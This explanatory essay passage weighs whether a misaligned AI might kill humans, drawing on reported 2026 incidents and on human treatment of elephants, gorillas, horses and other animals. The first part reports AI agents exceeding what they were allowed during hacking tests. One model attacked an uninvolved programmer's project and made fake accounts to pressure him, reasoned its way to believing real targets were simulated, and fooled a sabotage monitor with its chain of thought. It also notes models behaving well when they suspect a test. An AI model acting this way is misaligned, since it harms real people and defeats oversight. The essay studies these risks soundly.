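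The incident gives little support to the idea that AIs value their own survival above all else. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. One of them reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This fits Bostrom's point that a program with many copies may care more about its goal than about any one copy. But people could not count on such agents to accept a shutdown that would end the whole project.

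METR and a colleague from Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Sol sometimes took on the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and about 5% of the attackers were copies of Sol. Nearly all the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so nobody could query it. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and trace them back to training.

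### An attack on an uninvolved programmer

The other incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI asked the model to retrieve a secret from a simulated network, but gave it access to the real internet and switched off its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, but no harm resulted.

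The maintainer had no connection with the test, but Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the attack would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows are real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the researchers did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

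In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while a simulator supplied the internet's responses. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

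With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

An order therefore changed the model's behavior when information about the victim had not. An agent would behave this way if it gave some weight to its instructions and hardly any to the person it was attacking. The order may also have worked by removing doubt about what the test allowed, but the model had already answered correctly when asked what was allowed.

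Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In one case, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Simple confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. They call the pattern motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the model carry on.

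Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their words and actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

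The suspicion that the maintainer was simulated is a problem for the whole method. The suspicion was correct, because the replays were simulations. GPT-6 Astra noticed this so often that the researchers left the model out of the comparison.

Anthropic had found the same kind of reasoning in earlier incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In the most serious of these, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic first said the models had attacked because they thought the targets were simulated. In September 2026 it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written.

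One of Anthropic's experiments separates bias from confusion particularly well. In it, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier work. These copies were as intelligent as the model in the incident but had no attack to finish, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. However, the model did stand down in replays of the incident when the evidence was unambiguous.

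Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour looked more like carelessness. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Across all the incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

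### From present models to a superintelligence

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people often treat as one: that some present AIs resist shutdown in some situations, that some future AIs will too, and that some future AIs will resist even when resisting leads to an existential catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim and make the second more likely, but someone could accept both and reject the third. The same gap exists for the other motives, since an agent that attacks a stranger's software to pass a test might still refuse to kill the stranger.

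The incidents also happened in unusual conditions, after developers or testers had asked the agents to hack something and had turned safeguards off. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar incidents and found no others as serious as the four it already knew of, although an earlier, smaller search had missed one of those four. Training may also help. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

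Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a dangerous model might recognise the test and behave well. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would do serious harm if it could get away with it. A dangerous model passes a certain test 95% of the time, because it usually recognises the test, and a harmless model passes 99% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to only 9.6%, whereas a failure raises it to 36%. When UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research, it could not rule out that they had behaved well because they suspected a test. A superintelligence would presumably be better at spotting tests than either model.

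A superintelligence would also be better at finding arguments for what it was about to do. Greater intelligence might not correct an AI's factual mistakes, such as the belief that it is playing a game. Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, and did so when it had no attack to finish. Anthropic found that an AI monitor built to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour would have missed the incident, because the model's chain of thought convinced the monitor that the targets were simulated.

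Of the proposed motives for killing people, indifference is the best supported by the behavior of present AI systems. Agents trained by current methods have knowingly harmed uninvolved people, and gathered passwords and computing resources, because doing so seemed useful. But the argument for extinction also requires an AI whose goal would use up the resources people need to survive, whereas these agents wanted to pass one test. Many of the agents at OpenAI did far more than they needed to pass, partly because they wrongly believed a check existed.

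## What humans did to elephants, and why

Current AI systems are too weak to show what a superintelligence would do to people at its mercy. Humans have had elephants at their mercy for a few centuries, and have killed them for several of the reasons on Tegmark's list. Some of these motives led to far more deaths than others.

### Ivory and land

Over the past two centuries, people killed elephants in Africa mostly for ivory. Nineteenth-century buyers wanted it for piano keys, billiard balls and knife handles, and later ones mostly for carvings and personal seals. Africa had about 1.3 million elephants in 1979 but about 600,000 ten years later, mainly because of poaching. Another wave of poaching peaked in 2011. Dawson, in *Extinction*, puts the number killed for ivory that year at 25,000, while the biologist George Wittemyer and colleagues estimated about 40,000.

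Inventors developed early plastics in the 1860s partly to replace ivory in billiard balls, and plastic later replaced it on piano keys. But some buyers wanted ivory because it was rare and came from an elephant, so they would not accept a substitute. Similarly, better technology might protect people from an AI that wanted carbon or electricity, but not from one that wanted something only humans could supply.

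Some hunters killed elephants for sport, a motive that Tegmark doesn't list. Dialogue Earth reports that big-game hunting was fashionable among colonists in the nineteenth century and wiped out herds across Africa.

Elephants also died because people wanted their land. Asian elephants have lost nearly two thirds of their suitable habitat since 1700, largely to farms, plantations and logging. Farmers who cleared a forest did not need the elephants dead, so these deaths were a side effect. The losses are hard to count, because elephants that cannot find enough food may have fewer calves instead of dying. According to Dialogue Earth, some experts see poaching as partly a battle for land too, since killing the elephants leaves it open to development.

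### Crops, danger and damaged trees

An elephant can eat 150 kilograms of food a day, and a small herd can destroy a family's harvest in one night. Elephants also killed more than 2,800 people in India between 2019 and 2023. Villagers in Asia shoot, poison and electrocute elephants, and some in Sri Lanka hide explosives in fruit. Sri Lanka, which has roughly 7,000 elephants, recorded more than 450 elephant deaths from all causes in 2023.

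People sometimes kill these elephants as a nuisance or a threat, but more often they guard their fields with ditches, electric fences, firecrackers and beehives (elephants avoid bees). Killing is most tempting for a farmer who cannot afford a fence or replace a lost harvest. A weak AI would be in a similar position if it had no easy way to guard against people.

In South Africa's Kruger National Park, rangers killed elephants to protect the environment. The park's managers feared that a growing elephant population would destroy too many trees and ruin the habitat of other species. From 1967 they tried to keep the population near 7,000, about one elephant per square mile, and rangers shot the surplus, often whole family groups. Rangers had killed more than 14,000 elephants by the time the park stopped in 1994, under public pressure.

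The culls in Kruger are the closest real case to an AI killing people because of how they treat the planet. The park's managers valued elephants more as a population than as individuals. After the culls ended, the population grew to about 17,000 by 2015, and the managers turned to other measures, such as closing artificial waterholes to keep elephants from staying in one area all year. An AI that thought of humans this way might kill billions of them but would want to keep the rest.

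The Kruger culls killed fewer elephants in 27 years than poachers killed in 2011 alone. The ivory trade has clearly killed far more elephants in modern Africa than culling has, and probably far more than conflict with farmers. Habitat loss, conflict with people and capture for work have mattered more in Asia, where female elephants and many males have no visible tusks. Overall, elephants have suffered much more because people wanted their tusks or their land than because people feared them or objected to what they did.

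### Whether humans drove eight of eleven species extinct

Tegmark writes that humans have wiped out eight of the eleven elephant species, along with the "vast majority" of the animals in the other three. The count of species depends on which animals one includes and over what period. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues list the plant-eating land mammals weighing at least a tonne that have lived in roughly the past 129,000 years. Ten belong to the elephant family, and seven of those died out, including the woolly mammoth. The list omits island dwarf elephants that weighed less than a tonne, and adding one of these would give Tegmark's eight out of eleven.

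With more distant relatives such as mastodons, the list has 15 species, 12 of which died out. The ecologist Torsten Hauffe told ABC News, in Good Morning America's *Early humans likely prompted the demise of woolly mammoths*, that about 27 species of elephants and their relatives have died out over the longer period since early humans appeared. ElephantVoices' *Threats to Elephants* counts more than 180 species over 60 million years, most of which died out before humans existed.

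Tegmark's count is therefore reasonable for the last 129,000 years. But researchers disagree about whether humans were the cause.

Svenning and colleagues argue that humans drove many large mammals to extinction. Of the 57 species weighing at least a tonne, 46 died out, while very few small mammals did. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe but caused no similar loss of large animals. Elephants or their relatives had lived through many changes of climate, over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, before they vanished from both continents. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, which fits the spread of humans better than a single change in the global climate.

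*Trait-mediated speciation and human-driven extinctions in proboscideans* (Hauffe, Cantalapiedra and Silvestro, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from 2,118 fossil finds covering 175 species of elephants and their relatives. The study used a neural network to estimate how the extinction rate varied with climate, geography, body features and the presence of humans. The rate was five times higher where species overlapped with early humans, starting about 1.8 million years ago, and 17 times higher where they overlapped with modern humans. Temperature ranked only fourth among the influences on extinction.

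However, the model includes no direct evidence of hunting, and it uses broad geological periods to represent the presence of humans. It counts modern humans as present in Eurasia from 129,000 years ago, long before they had settled most of it. The model could therefore attribute to humans the effects of something else that changed at about the same time, although it is designed to separate out the effects of time and temperature.

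In *The rise and fall of proboscidean ecological diversity*, Cantalapiedra, Sanisidro and colleagues put more weight on climate. They found that extinctions began to increase about three million years ago, as the world cooled. Sharper increases began about 160,000 years ago in Eurasia and 75,000 years ago in the Americas, before modern humans settled in either place. In this account, hunting may have finished off species that were already declining.

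There is also evidence that the largest plant-eaters in Africa declined because few new species replaced those that died out. Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026), in *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, studied 396 species of hoofed mammals and elephants. When the climate was at its driest, the smallest species died out only about 15% faster than those weighing over a tonne, but produced new species 2.2 times as fast. The largest animals began to decline about four million years ago, before any human ancestor could hunt them.

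These findings are partly compatible, and Juan Cantalapiedra and Hauffe contributed to research on both sides. A dry climate could have reduced the number of species over millions of years, and humans could then have killed off many of the rest. But humans were not always involved. In *Direct dating of Pleistocene stegodon from Timor Island, East Nusa Tenggara*, Louys, Price and O'Connor (2016) dated a tusk from an extinct elephant relative to at least 130,000 years ago, long before the earliest evidence of people on Timor. They suspect that humans played no part in the extinction there.

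Researchers still disagree about why large animals in general died out. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23% blamed mainly humans, 23% mainly climate and 20% a mixture, while a third gave no main cause. Papers in ecology journals tended to favour human causes, while those in journals about the ice ages tended to favour climate. Humans probably caused or hastened several of the extinctions on Tegmark's list, but the claim that they caused all eight is too strong.

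Even where hunters caused an extinction, they may not have noticed it happening. The palaeontologist Emily Lindsey told Scientific American that hunters can wipe out a large species if they "kill slightly more than are being produced each year". Suppose there are 100,000 mammoths and deaths exceed births by 1% of the population each year. The last mammoth would die after about 1,150 years, but a hunter would see the herds shrink by only a quarter in 30 years. This doesn't take many hunters either. According to Our World in Data, the world had at most a few million people at the time.

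### Why three species are left

All three living elephant species have declined severely, according to surveys and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the global list of threatened species.

| Species | Number in the wild | Long-term change | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| African savanna elephant (endangered) | About 350,000 in 2014–15 | Down at least 60% in 50 years | Stable or growing in much of southern Africa, falling in many other places |
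| African forest elephant (critically endangered) | About 136,000 in 2024 | Down more than 86% in 31 years | The latest estimate is higher than the one before, mainly because of better surveys |
| Asian elephant (endangered) | About 50,000 | Down at least half in three generations | Falling in most countries |

Tegmark's "vast majority" is clearly right for forest elephants and may be right for African elephants as a whole. Foro CILAC's *Species extinction is 35 times faster since the appearance of humans* (2023) says elephant numbers fell from ten million in the early twentieth century to 450,000. But nobody counted Africa's elephants a century ago, so the ten million figure is a rough guess.

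Elephants survived partly because people changed the law. In 1989, governments agreed to ban the international ivory trade after Africa had lost about half its elephants in a decade. The United States nearly ended its domestic trade in 2016, and China closed its legal ivory market at the end of 2017. Poaching has declined since 2011. Parks and armed rangers have also protected many herds, and Botswana alone has about 130,000 elephants.

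Tourism gives governments a financial reason to protect elephants. Researchers estimated in 2016 that poaching cost African countries about $25 million a year in lost tourism. In savanna areas, tourism revenue from elephants can exceed the cost of protecting them. But this is usually not true in the forests of central Africa, where few tourists go and elephants are hard to see. Elephants there depend more on remoteness and on people who want them to exist even if they aren't profitable.

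Most people do very little for elephants, but their slight concern has helped keep all three species alive. That concern did not save most individual elephants, because the people who cared could not always stop those who wanted ivory or land.

### How far the analogy holds

The history of elephants supports Tegmark's point that a species can suffer terribly without anyone hating it. Pianists and farmers harmed elephants without being hostile to them. The history also supports the idea that victims might not foresee the motive. An elephant might understand that a lion wants meat, but not that a billiard player wants ivory for a ball that rolls evenly.

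Greater intelligence did give humans power over elephants, but this took much longer than the story suggests. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and Africa still had huge numbers of elephants in 1800. The change came with guns, steamships and a world market, which people developed by building on what earlier generations had learned. A superintelligence might need much less time, since AIs can copy what other AIs have learned. But it would still need tools, because intelligence alone would not give it power over people.

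The elephant comparison is weaker on the question of how an AI gets its goals. People make AI systems and can test them, shape their values or decide not to create them, though not reliably. Elephants had no such influence over humans. Their helplessness might resemble our position once a misaligned superintelligence exists, but not before then.

Humans also evolved to need many of the things elephants need, such as fresh water and fertile land. An AI would not need food or fertile soil, so it would compete with people for land only if its plans required much of the Earth.

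The order of events may differ too. Humans gained the power to kill elephants at will only gradually, and many people had come to value elephants by the time hunters could have driven them extinct. An AI might gain the power to kill people before anyone knew whether it valued them.

Tegmark thinks that exterminating the remaining elephants would be "relatively quick and easy" if every government worked together. He is probably right, but nobody has ever set out to kill all elephants. Their history is therefore better evidence about killing for use and as a side effect than about an AI that kills everyone as a precaution.

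The number of killers also mattered. A poacher who spared an elephant gained nothing, because the next poacher could take its tusks. Kruger's managers controlled their own herd and could keep it going indefinitely. Rival AIs might be more like the poachers, while a single AI that ruled the world would be more like the managers. But the managers wanted to keep elephants, and an AI might not want to keep people.

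### Other animals, other conclusions

Tegmark used a different animal, the ant, two years before *Life 3.0*. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he imagines someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill, even though the person doesn't hate ants. This illustrates harm as a side effect, but it is a poor example of extinction because no dam floods the whole planet, and the world still has about 20 quadrillion ants. People in the ants' place would survive unless the AI's projects reached everywhere they lived.

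Bostrom prefers to use gorillas as the example, since their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans have cleared their forests and hunted them, but guards, vets and tourism have also helped mountain gorillas recover from a few hundred to more than a thousand. The comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future, but not what will happen to it afterwards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. A moderate lead in intelligence may not give one species control over another.

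In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares discusses horses and cows. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about three million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. The number has since risen to nearly seven million, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping horses. Soares thinks people still keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same material into something more useful, and that cow numbers may collapse if growing meat in factories becomes practical.

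Other species do well because they are useful to one another. Ethiopian wolves could easily eat young gelada monkeys but usually leave them alone, perhaps because the wolves catch more rodents when they hunt among the monkeys. Similarly, people keep bees for honey and crop pollination.

| Animal | What has happened to it | What might happen to people in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | Many died for their tusks or land, but three species survive | Most might die, while a few lived under protection |
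| Ants | People destroy nests, but ants are everywhere | Many might die where the AI built, while others lived on elsewhere |
| Gorillas | People damaged their habitat, then protected some groups | Survival would depend on what the AI came to value |
| Horses | Machines replaced most of them, and people kept some for pleasure | A smaller number might live on if the AI liked them |
| Cows | People breed huge numbers and kill most of them young | Many might live under the AI's control until it found something better |
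| Bees | People keep them because their work is valuable | People might prosper for as long as the AI needed them |

Animals that resemble us have not always done better. Ecohustler's *Were animals the main victims of history* gives figures of 1.5 billion cattle and only 250,000 chimpanzees, our closest living relatives. Large numbers do not mean good lives, though, and most people would not want to live as a cow. What the analogy predicts also depends on the animal chosen, from extinction for mammoths to cooperation for bees. Choosing fairly would require knowing whether the AI needed people, whether it cared about them and how much of the Earth it would use, but the analogy was supposed to help answer those questions.

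### Turning animal cases into probabilities

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* averages over many animals instead of relying on one. It uses reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to a new event to give a starting estimate of its probability. One class is the arrival of species much more capable than those already present.

The calculation starts with an estimate that half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are not the only intelligent animals, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape whose arrival drove a species extinct. Dividing that 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives an extinction rate of 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Freitas-Groff also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction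 by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters did not raise it.

The result also depends on how you average such different numbers. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%. A geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes the square root, gives about 3%. For the class of newly capable species, Freitas-Groff gets a 6.7% risk of extinction over 50 years with a weighted ordinary average and 0.5% with a weighted geometric one.

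Freitas-Groff also uses other reference classes, such as asteroids, earlier inventions and product recalls. Different ways of combining them put the chance that superhuman AI drives humanity extinct by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Freitas-Groff uses the same method to estimate that AI would control about 16–26% of the resources humans now have. On these figures, AI is much more likely to gain a large share of power than to kill everyone.

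Freitas-Groff calls this a rough exercise and a starting point for further argument. Dividing by other apes is the most doubtful step. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have a large lead over every other species, as humans do, has no reason to divide by eight, let alone by 450. On the other hand, the starting figure of 50% assumes humans caused the extinctions. If climate caused half of them, the figure should be 25%.
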